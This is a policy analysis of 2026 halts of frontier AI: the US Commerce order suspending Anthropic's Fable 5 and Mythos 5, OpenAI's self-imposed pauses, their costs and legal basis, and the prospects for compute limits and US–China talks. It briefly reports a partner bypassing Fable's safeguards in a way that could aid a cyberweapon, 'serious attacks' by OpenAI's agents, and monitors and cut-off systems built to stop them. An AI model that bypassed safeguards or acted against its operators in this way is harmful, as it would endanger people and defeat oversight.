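The US government has also stopped a company from offering AI models. On the evening of June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

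Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department require an export license from a particular company immediately, without the usual public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The license requirement covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, so it may have hindered some research inside the company.

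The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Sacks, who had left the White House by then, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and that other companies' models could also find.

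The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it data centers. If that is right, a company with billions of dollars at stake still reported a problem that led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's best models. This is slight evidence that financial ties don't always keep companies quiet.

On June 26, the government allowed a limited group of vetted users to use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, it lifted the controls on both models and Anthropic began restoring access worldwide, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The restrictions had lasted 18 days. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $47 billion a year in May, or $2.3 billion over 18 days. Its loss must have been well below that, because the order covered only two models and customers could use others.

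Anthropic cooperated instead of suing, so no court has decided whether the order was lawful. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* points out that export controls traditionally cover things that leave a country, whereas users reach these models remotely while the weights stay on American servers. The same authority would be a poor basis for limiting training, because American staff who train a model on American chips and keep the weights in the country have arguably exported nothing.

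### Why short halts were possible

| | OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 | Anthropic models, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI | US Commerce Department |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Length | Two weeks, longer for the largest planned run | 11 days from the incident | 18 days |
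| Known or estimated cost | "Great cost", with no total given | One abandoned run, and at most about $140 million for idle chips at 2025 capacity | Well under $2.3 billion in revenue |
| Data centers | Customer services and other research continued | Customer services continued | No order to switch off any chips |

The investment in data centers didn't make stopping impossible. In all three cases, the company kept most of its income and could realistically end the halt by fixing a particular problem. A pause of several years would lack the first advantage if it also restricted inference, and the second if it had no agreed conditions for ending.

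OpenAI also had its own reasons to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused. Another serious attack by its agents could have frightened investors before the share sale and led to lawsuits. These reasons favor a halt long enough to repair the safeguards, but they weaken once competitors start to catch up.

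Governments may therefore find it easier to make training conditional on safety tests than to set a fixed limit on compute. OpenAI's safeguards increase the demand for compute, because monitoring also needs chips. If a cap limited a company's total stock of chips, the company would have to divide them between monitoring and research, and might be tempted to monitor less.

The pauses have also improved OpenAI's ability to stop quickly. In September, its monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes of the incident, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A regulator could require every large developer to have such a system. But OpenAI controls this one, so a foreign government would still have to take the company's word that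 training had stopped.

The June order is better evidence about the government's power than about its willingness to restrain the industry. Trump administration officials were already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other companies' models with comparable abilities. The government acted quickly against Anthropic but might still protect other companies.

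### The prospects for federal and international limits

None of the AI bills now before Congress is likely to become law in its present form. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Democratic committee chairs will then be able to hold hearings and bring bills to a vote. But Trump could veto them, and the three main bills have far too little Republican support for an override. In November, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

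Reporting requirements have the best chance, particularly if supporters can attach them to a bill that Congress has to pass, as they are trying to do with the Chip Security Act. Some developers would support more. Dario Amodei argued in June that the government should be able to block the release of a model that outside testers find unacceptably dangerous. That power would not limit the compute used for training. A binding compute cap looks unlikely before Trump's term ends in January 2029 unless he changes course, which a serious incident could lead him to do. The June order came from an administration that generally opposes regulation, and it took effect within hours.

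Talks with China are at an even earlier stage. At their September meeting, Trump and Xi agreed to share information on AI dangers and to coordinate on safety, Condon reports. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that after they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said AI should stay "always under human control". Both governments could accept those words without changing how many chips they run. Sharing information about incidents would be useful even without inspectors, but a joint limit on training would require them, and neither government has publicly offered to let the other's inspectors into its data centers.
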